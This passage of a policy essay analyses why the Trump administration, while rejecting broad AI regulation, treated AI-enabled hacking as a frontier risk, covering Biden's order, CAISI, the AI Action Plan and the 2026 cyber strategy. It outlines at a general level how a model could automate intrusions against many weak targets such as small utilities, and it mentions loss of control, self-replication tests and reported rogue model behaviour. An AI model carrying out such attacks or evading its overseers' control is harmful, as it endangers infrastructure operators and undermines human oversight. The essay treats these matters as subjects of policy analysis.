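# AI-enabled hacking as the frontier AI risk accepted by governments that oppose broad AI regulation

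## Governments that oppose AI regulation and still worry about hacking

AI-enabled hacking is the use of artificial intelligence to find weaknesses in computer systems and break in through them. The second Trump administration took office opposed to AI safety rules, but it has been readier to act on hacking than on any other danger attributed to advanced AI. Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI safety order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI said they would give the Commerce Department early access to their new models for testing. A month later, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary federal review for models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold.

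Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called the abrupt change a 180 in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026). The article also quotes Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, who told a television interviewer that the administration was studying a process to release models only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". That comparison is far from deregulation, because the Food and Drug Administration keeps a new medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and works.

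The immediate trigger was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that proved very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how officials who had sneered at AI safety belatedly came to see that the concerns had some merit. That account may be right, but it doesn't explain why their views changed most on hacking. The order Trump had revoked also covered biological weapons and AI systems that escape human control, but neither counts toward the threshold in the order he signed.

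A deregulatory national-security government opposes broad rules for AI developers but treats some AI capabilities as security matters.

### What a model adds to an attack

All large programs contain mistakes. A vulnerability is a mistake that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner never intended, and an exploit is a working method of using that vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so has had zero days to fix.

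Breaking into an organization usually takes several steps. The attacker maps which machines are reachable from the internet, identifies their software, looks for a vulnerability, and writes and tests an exploit. Once inside, the attacker collects passwords and moves from machine to machine until they find something worth stealing or breaking. Each step takes skill, and most take patience. The shortage of people who can do all of them has protected many badly defended systems.

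Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, erode it in several ways. A model can search far more code for flaws than a person can. It can write an exploit and revise it when it fails. When a developer connects the model to tools that let it issue commands and read the results, it can run many steps of the chain with nobody directing it. A model's offensive cyber capability is its ability to find weaknesses and use them to break in or cause damage.

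A hypothetical water utility serves a town of four thousand people. One employee handles both the computers and the billing. The pumps run on a control program bought twelve years ago, which the employee can reach from home through a remote-access tool that nobody has updated. So far no skilled criminal has bothered with the utility, because a week of expert work would earn very little. If a model can do that work cheaply and unattended, even small targets like this can be worth attacking, because an attacker can run the model against this utility and five hundred others overnight and see in the morning which ones it broke into.

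The same model could also help the utility. Its employee, or the company that sells the control program, could run the model before an attacker does and fix the flaws it finds. An intelligence agency could use it to look for flaws in the software that runs another country's pumps. Defenders, criminals and spies all want the same capability, and this shapes the politics around it.

Four American bodies come up repeatedly in what follows:

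- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests AI models. Its name until June 2025 was the AI Safety Institute.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals-intelligence agency, and it also protects classified government systems.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal systems and helps the operators of infrastructure, water utilities included.
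- The National Cyber Director is the White House official who coordinates cyber policy.

Only CAISI began as an AI body. The other three are older than the current worry about frontier models.

### Biden's order of 2023

The baseline is Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the text of the order, covers discrimination, privacy, jobs and many other subjects. Its provisions on dangerous models depend on a single definition.

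A "dual-use foundation model", under that definition, is a model trained on broad data, generally without human labeling, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and with uses across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The drafters gave three examples of such tasks:

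1. Making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. Giving attackers a powerful means of hacking many different kinds of target, because the model finds the vulnerabilities and exploits them automatically.
3. Permitting a model to evade human control or oversight by deception or obfuscation.

The definition covered any model that would be dangerous without its safeguards, even if the developer had added them. The item on evading control overlaps with what people now call loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' instructions in ways they cannot stop or correct.

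The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. It required companies developing these models, or intending to, to tell the government about their training plans, their protections against model theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. Until federal testing guidance existed, the results had to cover biological weapons, finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, using software to influence events, and self-replication. The White House temporarily used computing power to define which models were in scope. A model was covered if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if its training data were mainly biological sequences. Computing power is a poor direct measure of what a model can do, but a company knows the figure before training starts, when the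 model's capabilities are still unknown.

Hacking was one of three dangers in the order's definition, but the order did more about some of them than others. In a subsection on infrastructure and cybersecurity, Biden told agencies to assess AI risks to critical infrastructure every year, with CISA coordinating, and told the Defense and Homeland Security departments to run pilot projects using AI to help find and fix flaws in government software. Another provision aimed to make American cloud companies report foreigners who rented their computers to train models useful for hacking. It drew on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity that Barack Obama had declared in 2015. Biological and other mass-casualty weapons also had a subsection, which included a plan for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Evasion of human control appeared in the definition, and the self-replication tests touched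 on it, but it had no subsection and the order assigned it to no department.

### The break of early 2025

Trump's revocation was item 59 in a list of 78 presidential actions he canceled on his first day. The White House order that canceled them, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), reprinted in a congressional document, opens with complaints about diversity programs, the border and climate policy, but no argument about AI.

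The same document includes a letter that Trump sent to the Speaker of the House on March 17, 2025. Biden's AI order had amended the 2015 emergency, so Trump had to report to Congress that he had revoked the amendment. He added that the emergency itself "remains in effect". A notice required by statute is weak evidence of his intentions. Still, the legal basis for action against foreign hackers outlasted the AI order that had partly relied on it, while the worry about loss of control had no comparable legal basis.

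Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made it US policy to sustain and enhance "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He also had them review all actions agencies had taken under Biden's order and identify any that conflicted with the new policy or hindered it, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind them.

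Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes this as an instruction to terminate all of Biden's measures on advanced models. The wording was narrower and let agencies keep activities that did not hinder American dominance. Because national security was among the stated aims, officials had a reasonable argument for continuing to test models for hacking ability. But compulsory reporting by companies lost its basis when Biden's order was revoked.

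Vice President JD Vance gave the fullest public statement of the new attitude on February 11, 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). More than 60 nations, including China, signed the summit's declaration on responsible AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not (PBS, *Vance rails against excessive regulation at Paris AI summit*).

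Two other officials criticized the fears themselves. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex" and a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, complained that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". These quotations are fragments of longer statements and are taken from Platformer, a newsletter critical of the administration whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

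### The case against AI safety rules

This position rested partly on a concern about regulatory capture, which happens when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, often by supporting rules that established firms can afford and newcomers cannot. Vance said the most aggressive demands for regulation very often came from companies that already had an advantage in the market, and that a government should ask whom a proposed safety rule would really help. That is a fair question, because the firms warning about the danger also sell the product, and outsiders have had trouble checking their warnings.

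Another objection is that regulation harms innovation. Vance's example was the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. He said small firms face endless compliance costs or the risk of massive fines, and that some simply block European users. He did not want his government to be the one to "snuff out the startups and the grad students". This harm is hard to see because nobody can count the products that never existed. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a sympathetic commentary the Washington think tank published on the day of the speech, also argues that if layers of regulation hobble Western technology companies, autocratic governments will fill the gap, and free speech and privacy will suffer along with market share.

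The capture argument only partly fits the order that Trump revoked. Graduate students do not train models with 10²⁶ operations, and companies above that threshold had to report to the government but did not need a license. But the threshold was provisional, and the Commerce Department could change it. Biden also asked for recommendations on regulating the training, deployment, publication or use of models that might help someone build mass-casualty weapons, which gave some support to the suspicion that reporting was a first step toward licensing. The R Street Institute's description of Biden's approach as "fundamentally fear-based" is less well supported. Biden began the order by crediting AI with "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril", and the pilot projects on government software were meant to realize some of that promise.

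Vance qualified his dismissal of AI safety, saying it did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". He said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence, capture foreign data and spread propaganda, and he promised to block them. He also warned that buying subsidized equipment from such regimes lets them into a country's information infrastructure. Near the end, he described holding the Marquis de Lafayette's saber and spoke of weapons that are dangerous in the wrong hands but tools of liberty in the right ones. He did not mention AI models that hack, but his speech allowed for concern about a danger that comes from foreign enemies, involves theft and intrusion, and resembles a weapon a friendly state might want to hold.

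### Five explanations and what each would predict

There are five explanations for why these governments accepted hacking as a risk but not other AI dangers. Three depend on something particular about hacking as a political issue, and the two rival explanations are simpler or more cynical.

Governments that oppose broad AI regulation may accept hacking as a risk because existing agencies can handle it. Hacking was a government problem long before frontier models, and there are already agencies, laws and emergency powers to deal with it, as well as officials whose careers depend on it. A president who dislikes new regulators can give the work to existing agencies. If this explanation is right, the work should go mostly to bodies such as the NSA and CISA, under current statutes, and resemble what they already do, such as sharing warnings, repairing software and protecting networks. Loss of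 control, which no department was responsible for even under Biden, should get little attention. But biological weapons also have old laws and established agencies, so if agency fit were enough on its own, they should have received about as much government attention as hacking.

Rivalry with China may explain why a government that opposes AI regulation still acts on hacking. Officials can describe hacking as something China does to America, so a government that promises to beat China can act without seeming to change its mind. If this explanation is right, the measures should fall hardest on foreigners, through export controls and protections against theft, and go easy on American companies where there is no foreign link. A restriction that mainly hurt American firms or allied customers would be evidence against the explanation. But rivalry with China was also the best argument for leaving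 AI alone, and R Street used it that way. Because officials can cite China to justify either a rule or the absence of one, the fact that they cite it proves little.

Officials may accept the risk of AI-enabled hacking because they can do so without believing that AI could escape human control or kill people on a vast scale. An official who thinks a model will break into a bank concedes nothing to the people Sacks had mocked. If this explanation is right, we would expect officials to talk about vulnerabilities and national security and avoid the vocabulary of AI safety. Goldman observed this in May 2026, writing that the new push for evaluations leaned less on existential danger than on immediate security risks. The harder test comes when an AI system breaks into something on its own initiative, which is both hacking and a failure of control. We would expect officials who want to avoid catastrophe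 claims to treat it only as a security lapse. Klare gives some reason to doubt this, because he lists rogue behavior by advanced models among the developments that made the administration reconsider.

**Demonstrated capability.** Governments may have accepted the hacking risk because it can be demonstrated, with politics playing little part. A skeptic can watch an exploit run, but forecasts about engineered pandemics or escaped AI can't be checked that way. If this explanation is right, policy should closely follow demonstrations, with little activity before Mythos and a great deal after. Governments with quite different views on regulation should react in similar ways, and another danger demonstrated just as plainly should get a similar response. This explanation is easily confused with the one based on hacking's distance from claims of catastrophe, because being easy to demonstrate is part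 of what keeps hacking out of the dispute over those claims. The two could be distinguished if officials saw convincing evidence of some other AI danger and still declined to act on it, which this explanation doesn't predict.

The US government has its own use for AI that can hack, since the NSA's work includes breaking into foreign systems. Platformer reports that the agency was already using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft products, and Klare notes that Trump's directives of June 2026 called for the national-security establishment to adopt AI faster, alongside the new safeguards. If the government mainly wanted these models for its own hacking, it would probably push harder for its own access than for limits on others, and punish companies that refused to supply it. It would also have a reason to keep the zero-days its models find secret, whereas a government focused on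 defense would want them fixed. Chowdhury raised a related worry with Goldman, that the administration would control evaluations and use them as a political tool. A sign of this would be unequal treatment of companies whose models have similar capabilities.

These explanations can be true together, and they partly answer different questions. A demonstration might explain when the government acted, while agency fit might explain the form its response took. Officials also probably had different motives, since Platformer describes some phasing out Anthropic's models while others worked to spread them through federal agencies.

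The evidence for any motive is also poor. Officials choose public words to suit an audience, and a phrase like "national security" commits them to nothing and offends almost nobody. Hassett made his drug comparison on May 6, 2026, but less than four weeks later Trump signed an order under which companies submit their models voluntarily, a choice drug makers don't have. Reports from unnamed sources are weak evidence for a different reason. The first accounts of a planned review came from officials who spoke anonymously to The New York Times, and people who leak a plan may be trying to test reactions to it, stop it or frighten a company. Decisions with practical consequences are better evidence: which agency got the authority, whether companies could refuse, who lost access to a model, and which dangers the drafters left out when they could easily have included them.

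## The renamed safety institute and the AI Action Plan

Four official documents from June 2025 to March 2026 show which AI risks the Trump administration acknowledged in writing before Mythos Preview changed the debate. Hacking appears as early as the first document, and usually near the top of the list, which suggests that officials cared about it before a model had proved good at it. But the measures described below mostly assign work to agencies, which may lack the staff or money to do it.

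### From safety to standards

Biden's Commerce Department had set up the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. After the change of government, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), published on May 29, reported the planned new name, citing two sources. One of them had seen an early draft press release, under which the institute would keep largely the same responsibilities. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name without the word "safety".

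Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced the change at a black-tie gala in a Washington hotel, where his remarks were more revealing than the official release. The Georgetown Dish, a local news site, recorded him telling guests that AI safety is "sort of an opinion-based model", whereas Commerce is "the standards department" and does cyber most successfully of all. *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), published by the event's host, Washington AI Network, also quotes him describing the center as "a place where people voluntarily go" for analysis and standards.

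Lutnick's remarks include two of the five explanations. One is agency fit, since he wanted his department to work on what it already did well and gave cybersecurity as his example. He also dismissed AI safety as opinion, which distanced his department somewhat from claims about catastrophe. He was giving a party speech, not setting policy, and may simply have liked the phrase. Still, few officials have explained so directly why one kind of AI risk suited them better than another.

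In the written version, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI "secure to our national security standards". The following day, Carvão (2025), a technology-policy fellow at Harvard, called this language somewhat contradictory. It makes more sense if Lutnick accepted national security as a category but objected to what Biden's officials had included in it.

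The department gave CAISI six tasks:

1. Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
2. Make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.
3. Assess what American and adversary AI systems can do, how widely people are adopting foreign systems, and how the international competition stands.
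4. Look for security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways in.
5. Coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies on developing and running tests.
6. Represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and help ensure that the United States dominates international AI standards.

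Participation was voluntary for companies. Much of the tasks' focus is also foreign, as the explanation based on rivalry with China would predict. But the second task applies to American developers, and it mattered most when the government later became alarmed about American models.

### What "demonstrable" lets in

CAISI was to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The department did not define "demonstrable", but in ordinary use a demonstrable risk is one that a tester can show to a skeptic.

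Hacking fits that description very well. Testers can build a copy of a company's network with known flaws, seal it off from the internet, and have a model try to break in and get a protected file. The model either gets the file or fails, so people with very different views about the future of AI can accept the result, although they may argue about how closely the test network resembles a well-defended real one.

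The danger from biological and chemical weapons is harder to demonstrate than the danger from hacking, because testers cannot responsibly carry out the last step, which would produce a working weapon. Instead, they measure something short of that, such as whether a model can solve laboratory problems that normally need an expert, and then judge how far that help would take a novice. The results are useful evidence, but they demonstrate only part of the danger, and the rest is a forecast. Lutnick's department still put both kinds of weapon on the list. Like hacking, they involve a human attacker and a kind of harm that governments were preparing for long before language models existed.

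Loss of control is missing from the list, though parts of that risk can be tested. Biden's order asked companies for tests of self-replication, and a laboratory can check whether a model can copy itself onto another machine. No laboratory can show in advance that a future system will do this against its developers' wishes and that they will be unable to stop it. An official who wants demonstrations can therefore dismiss the whole subject, including the parts that can already be tested. Still, the words "such as" left CAISI free to add to the list.

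Bias isn't on the list either, because the sentence covers only risks to national security. Yet few AI risks are easier to demonstrate. A researcher can give a hiring model two résumés that are identical except for the name, repeat the test a thousand times and measure the difference in results. The omission is therefore hard to explain if officials simply followed the evidence. To qualify, a risk had to look like a security matter and also be something other than what Lutnick called opinion. Hacking met both conditions more easily than the other risks did.

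The list leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, which Biden's definition had included. The White House put them back seven weeks later, so the list should not be read as a carefully drawn boundary.

### The taskforce that carried on

CAISI also inherited the government's arrangements for testing models across agencies. The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce dates from November 20, 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the institute chaired it and the founding members were:

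- the Defense Department, including its AI office and the NSA
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

Each agency was to lend specialists and equipment, help develop new tests, and take part in joint risk assessments and red-team exercises. A small standards office needs that help because a tester at NIST may be unable to tell whether, for example, a model's plausible answer about enriching uranium is right, but someone at an Energy Department laboratory can.

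Under Biden, the taskforce's subjects were nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities "and more". The list didn't name loss of control. Some of the narrowing that critics blame on Lutnick had therefore already happened in the institute's work with the security agencies, which brought the subjects they already knew.

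In May 2026, NIST updated the page to report that TRAINS had continued to expand under CAISI and included participants from more than ten agencies. This is NIST's account of its own work, and the number of agencies is little indication of how many models they tested or what they found. But a government that wanted to stop testing AI models for dangerous capabilities could easily have let the taskforce lapse. TRAINS supports the argument from agency fit, although nuclear and biological weapons fitted the agencies just as well as hacking did.

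### Continuity or a change of priorities

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that the body's primary role looked "more or less the same", because it would still evaluate models, write guidance and make voluntary agreements with companies. Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which quotes him, adds that NIST had begun its work on evaluating AI during Trump's first term. That may be true, but an organization that wants such work to continue also has an obvious reason to tell a Republican administration that the work was partly the administration's own idea.

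*Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) makes the opposing case. It points out that the old institute started from the premise that beneficial AI depends on safety. The paper considers the new focus on security measurable "but potentially narrow", because safety is broader and includes long-term risks and catastrophic threats. It also notes that OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to reimagine the institute as a single "front door" to the government for AI companies. Three months later, Lutnick's department described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact".

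This reverses Vance's argument about regulatory capture, because OpenAI, a leading company, asked for an easier route through the government and got something very similar. This doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the decision, since companies in any industry commonly ask for a single point of contact.

Carvão and colleagues also analyzed the 10,068 public comments on the planned AI strategy. They classified 41% of the submissions from large technology companies as favoring acceleration, while nearly 94% of those from civil society dealt with public-interest concerns, responsible AI and safety. The figures suggest that the administration chose a narrower approach despite receiving plenty of support for a broader one, although people who comment on federal consultations are not representative of the public.

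The case for continuity is stronger for testing, since CAISI kept its parent agency, its voluntary agreements and its taskforce. The critics are more persuasive about long-term research with no obvious adversary, because none of the six tasks explicitly includes it. If CAISI keeps its tests but no longer has a reason to look for other risks, it has changed, even if its work looks much the same.

### The Action Plan and its division of labor

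On July 23, 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the strategy those comments were meant to inform. The plan is mostly about building data centers, power lines and chip factories, and about exporting to allies. Kratsios and Sacks signed it with Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. They accused Biden's order of foreshadowing "an onerous regulatory regime" but also committed the government to monitoring "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI".

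The AI Action Plan's passage on frontier models lists cyberattacks first, followed by chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The White House gave CAISI the lead in evaluating these models, working with their developers and agencies with relevant expertise. CAISI would also examine adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and other malicious behavior. Under the plan, CAISI, the Energy and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies were to recruit leading AI researchers to continue this work.

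The AI Action Plan gives an odd reason for testing American models. It argues that because the United States leads in AI, dangers found in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. The foreign threat thus makes it politically acceptable to inspect American companies' products. This supports the China explanation, but only a little, because the tests would work the same way if China had no AI industry.

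For infrastructure, the White House predicted that better coding skills would make AI more useful for both cyber offense and defense. It noted that many owners of critical infrastructure have little money and suggested that AI tools could help them keep up. The measures were these:

- **Sharing threats.** The Department of Homeland Security would lead a new AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, working with CAISI and the National Cyber Director. Banks and power companies already had centers of this type, through which members warn one another about attacks.
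- **Guidance.** Homeland Security would also advise companies on fixing and responding to AI-specific vulnerabilities.
- **Known flaws.** Federal agencies would pass on AI vulnerabilities they knew about, using existing channels for reporting software flaws.

These measures mix two problems: a model breaking into a water utility, and an attacker tampering with an AI system the utility uses, for example by corrupting its training data. Much of the plan's cyber section is about the second problem. An "AI-specific vulnerability" is a weakness in an AI product, and fixing all of them would not make the utility's old pump-control program any safer. The plan's main response to models that hack was to have CAISI test them.

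The plan also gave incident response largely to cybersecurity bodies. NIST and CAISI would work with industry to bring AI into the standards and equipment of response teams. CISA's playbooks for handling intrusions would take account of AI systems and require security chiefs to consult their agencies' AI officers. The Defense and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence would encourage sharing information about AI vulnerabilities.

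This last task came under Executive Order 14306, which Trump had signed on June 6, three days after Lutnick's statement. Its title refers to sustaining "select efforts" in cybersecurity and amending two earlier orders, including Obama's 2015 order on malicious hacking. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order entirely, but he amended his predecessors' cybersecurity orders and kept part of them.

Agency fit predicts almost all of these arrangements. Existing bodies do the work with existing instruments, and the one new organization copies a familiar design. The exception is CAISI, which leads the evaluations although it is an AI office with no history as a security agency. Klare reports that the June 2026 order gave the NSA the decision about which models count as covered.

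Specialists in AI policy liked these sections more than one might have expected from the administration's speeches. Bullock (2025) wrote *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* for the Institute for Law & AI on the day the plan was released. He praised the evaluations of frontier models and called incident planning a way to gain resilience "without directly burdening innovation". That is probably much of its appeal to a deregulatory government. He also warned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

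By November the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was arguing that technical expertise remained concentrated in a handful of companies, and that voluntary information sharing with the government would probably prove insufficient as those companies had more to lose from transparency (CNAS, 2025). A company with nothing to hide loses little by submitting its model, so a voluntary system is tested mainly when a company has a dangerous model and a competitor is about to release one.

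### Biological weapons in the same plan

In 2025 the administration acknowledged biological risk from AI as well as hacking. The Action Plan has a separate section on biosecurity, which uses firmer language than any of the cyber sections.

The White House wanted every institution that receives federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It asked for a way to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Its science office would bring suppliers together to share data about suspicious customers, since a buyer refused by one company may otherwise try another. CAISI and the national security agencies would build and maintain the AI evaluations. Biden's executive order had also included a plan for screening DNA purchases.

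The compulsory part applies to laboratories and, through them, to DNA suppliers. AI developers have no new duty, presumably because someone who gets instructions for a pathogen from a model still has to obtain the materials, and the government can impose checks at that point. An attacker with a working exploit, however, may need only an internet connection. Defenders can fix the software first, but they have to do it in thousands of places, including small utilities.

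This difference may help explain why biological weapons, which the administration clearly took seriously in 2025, did not count toward the June 2026 order's threshold. A government that dislikes regulating models can use a good checkpoint elsewhere if there is one, but for hacking, the model itself is one of the few checkpoints available. This reasoning does not appear in the documents or in any of the five explanations, so it remains a conjecture. But it explains the different treatment of the two accepted risks better than agency fit does, because both risks had agencies.

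### Control without catastrophe

The Action Plan also calls for research that AI safety researchers had wanted for years. The White House gave the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research-funding agency, the lead on a program in AI interpretability, AI control systems and adversarial robustness, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation as collaborators (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents).

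Interpretability research tries to work out why a model produced a particular output. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail. AI control, as safety researchers usually mean it, covers ways of preventing an AI system from doing serious damage even if its goals turn out to be bad. The plan does not define the term and may use it in a more modest sense. It also proposes a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security vulnerabilities. It calls for the three research subjects to have priority in a forthcoming national research strategy, but does not specify an amount of funding.

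The AI Action Plan justifies all this on military grounds. Developers often cannot explain a model's output, which makes its behavior hard to predict, and unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense "or other applications where lives are at stake". A commander who cannot predict what a targeting model will do has a control problem, whether or not he worries about AI takeover. The plan never mentions an AI system deceiving or escaping its developers.

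So this government was willing to address at least one frontier risk other than hacking. Sacks put his name to a research program that the people he had ridiculed would have been glad to write. He could do so because the plan recommends the remedy without asserting that the danger exists. Bullock welcomed the passage for recognizing how much interpretability matters to national security. The episode is good evidence for the explanation that hacking was accepted because it was distant from claims about catastrophe, since another subject became acceptable once somebody described it in other terms.

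Research is also easy to accept because it delays no product. Officials who fund work on AI control have not agreed to hold back a model that fails a control test. The plan contained no such commitment on hacking either. If CAISI tested a model and found it alarming, the developer could still release it.

### The Cyber Strategy and the AI framework

The White House published the seven-page *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* on March 6, 2026. It treats AI almost entirely as something useful. The government would use AI tools to "detect, divert, and deceive" attackers, protect the data centers and models behind America's lead, and adopt agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out many steps on their own, to "securely scale network defense and disruption". The strategy does not mention testing models before release or warn that an American model might help attackers.

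In its cyber strategy, the Trump administration promised to deploy "the full suite" of defensive and offensive cyber operations and to defeat adversaries before they breach American networks. As evidence of its resolve, it cited the seizure of $15 billion from online scammers, an operation against Iran's nuclear facilities, and the capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, during which American operators left their opponents "blind and uncomprehending". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026) led with the plan to "unleash" the private sector through new incentives to identify and disrupt hostile networks.

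That revives an old argument about "hack-back", in which a private company attacks its attackers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, listed as unsettled who would vet the companies and approve their targets, whether the companies would be liable for mistakes, and what might happen to the country if one of them hit the wrong network. The National Cyber Director had said an action plan would accompany the strategy, but the plan does not seem to have come out with it.

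The word "disruption" supports the theory that the state wanted this capability for itself. The White House was proposing to use AI agents to interfere with other people's computers, and it announced this before it had any policy on private companies' models that could do the same. This is better evidence than a remark from an unnamed official, but it does not show that the wish to use such models caused the later safeguards. The strategy has no plan for obtaining frontier models or for keeping them from anyone else, and the Congressional Research Service observed that each of its six pillars resembled earlier government policy.

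The strategy gives the China explanation little support. It names neither China nor Russia, although readers could guess who was meant by vendors of "low cost" AI with built-in censorship and surveillance. Deep cuts to CISA, which Fattahi (2026) pointed out in *Trump's Cyber Strategy*, are a bigger problem for the agency-fit explanation. In *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy*, EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, found no detailed plan for how CISA would meet its duties with limited capacity. If officials trusted established agencies to handle hacking, it is strange that they were weakening the one that defends civilian systems. Perhaps they valued the familiar legal channel more than the people working in it, or cared more about offense than defense.

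Two weeks after the strategy, the White House published proposals for AI legislation. Its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal body to regulate AI. One recommendation, on frontier models, would ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand what these models can do, assess the security implications and plan countermeasures with developers. It does not mention hacking or any other specific danger. It appears between a proposal on scams aimed at elderly people and one on AI grants for small businesses.

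*A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, said that frontier AI risks were "not a major focus" of the framework. It also stressed that the framework's recommendations are not binding and give no instructions to federal agencies. The recommendations' underlying goal was to stop states from writing their own AI laws, including laws on how companies develop AI. However, CSET thought that helping agencies understand the security risks of frontier models might win support from both parties.

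The framework's most demanding proposals concern children. AI services that minors are likely to use would have to check ages and add features to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. A government that opposes broad AI regulation can evidently support compulsory rules when the harm is familiar and the victims are sympathetic. Hacking was special among the dangers of highly capable models, but not among AI harms in general.

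The four documents weaken the claim that demonstrated capability alone explains officials' focus on hacking. Officials had singled out hacking as a risk in models by June 2025, well before Mythos. But they attached no consequence to it, such as a threshold or a review before release, and by March 2026 the subject had shrunk to a general clause about technical capacity. A convincing demonstration could still explain why the issue later became urgent.

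### Which risks survived

| Risk | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Cyber Strategy and AI framework, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Named as demonstrable; CAISI to test for it | CAISI tests models; Homeland Security leads threat sharing | AI as a tool for defense and disruption; a general clause on assessing frontier models |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named beside cybersecurity | CAISI tests models; compulsory DNA-order screening for federally funded research | Nothing specific |
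| Loss of control | Absent | Absent as a danger, but research on interpretability and control | Nothing specific |
| Bias | Absent | Diversity language to leave NIST's guidance; government to buy only "objective" models | Complaints about ideological bias in foreign AI; limits on government pressure over content |
| Misinformation | Only as malign foreign influence | To leave NIST's guidance; tests of Chinese models for party talking points | A promise to expose hostile propaganda |

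"Dropped" is too simple a description for the bottom two rows. In the AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to delete references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Yet on the same page, it told the government to buy large language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". The plan also asked CAISI to research whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. CAISI later built its own censorship test for its evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, Tom's Hardware reported.

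Bias therefore remained a federal concern, but the government had changed its view of who was biased. Misinformation remained a concern mainly when a foreign government was spreading it, with a smaller exception for AI-generated fake evidence in American courts. The China explanation predicts this pattern, which is clearer for bias and misinformation than for hacking. Officials could study chatbot propaganda only in Chinese models, whereas CAISI's mandate to test for hacking covered American models from the start.

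## Chinese hackers and Chinese models as the threat

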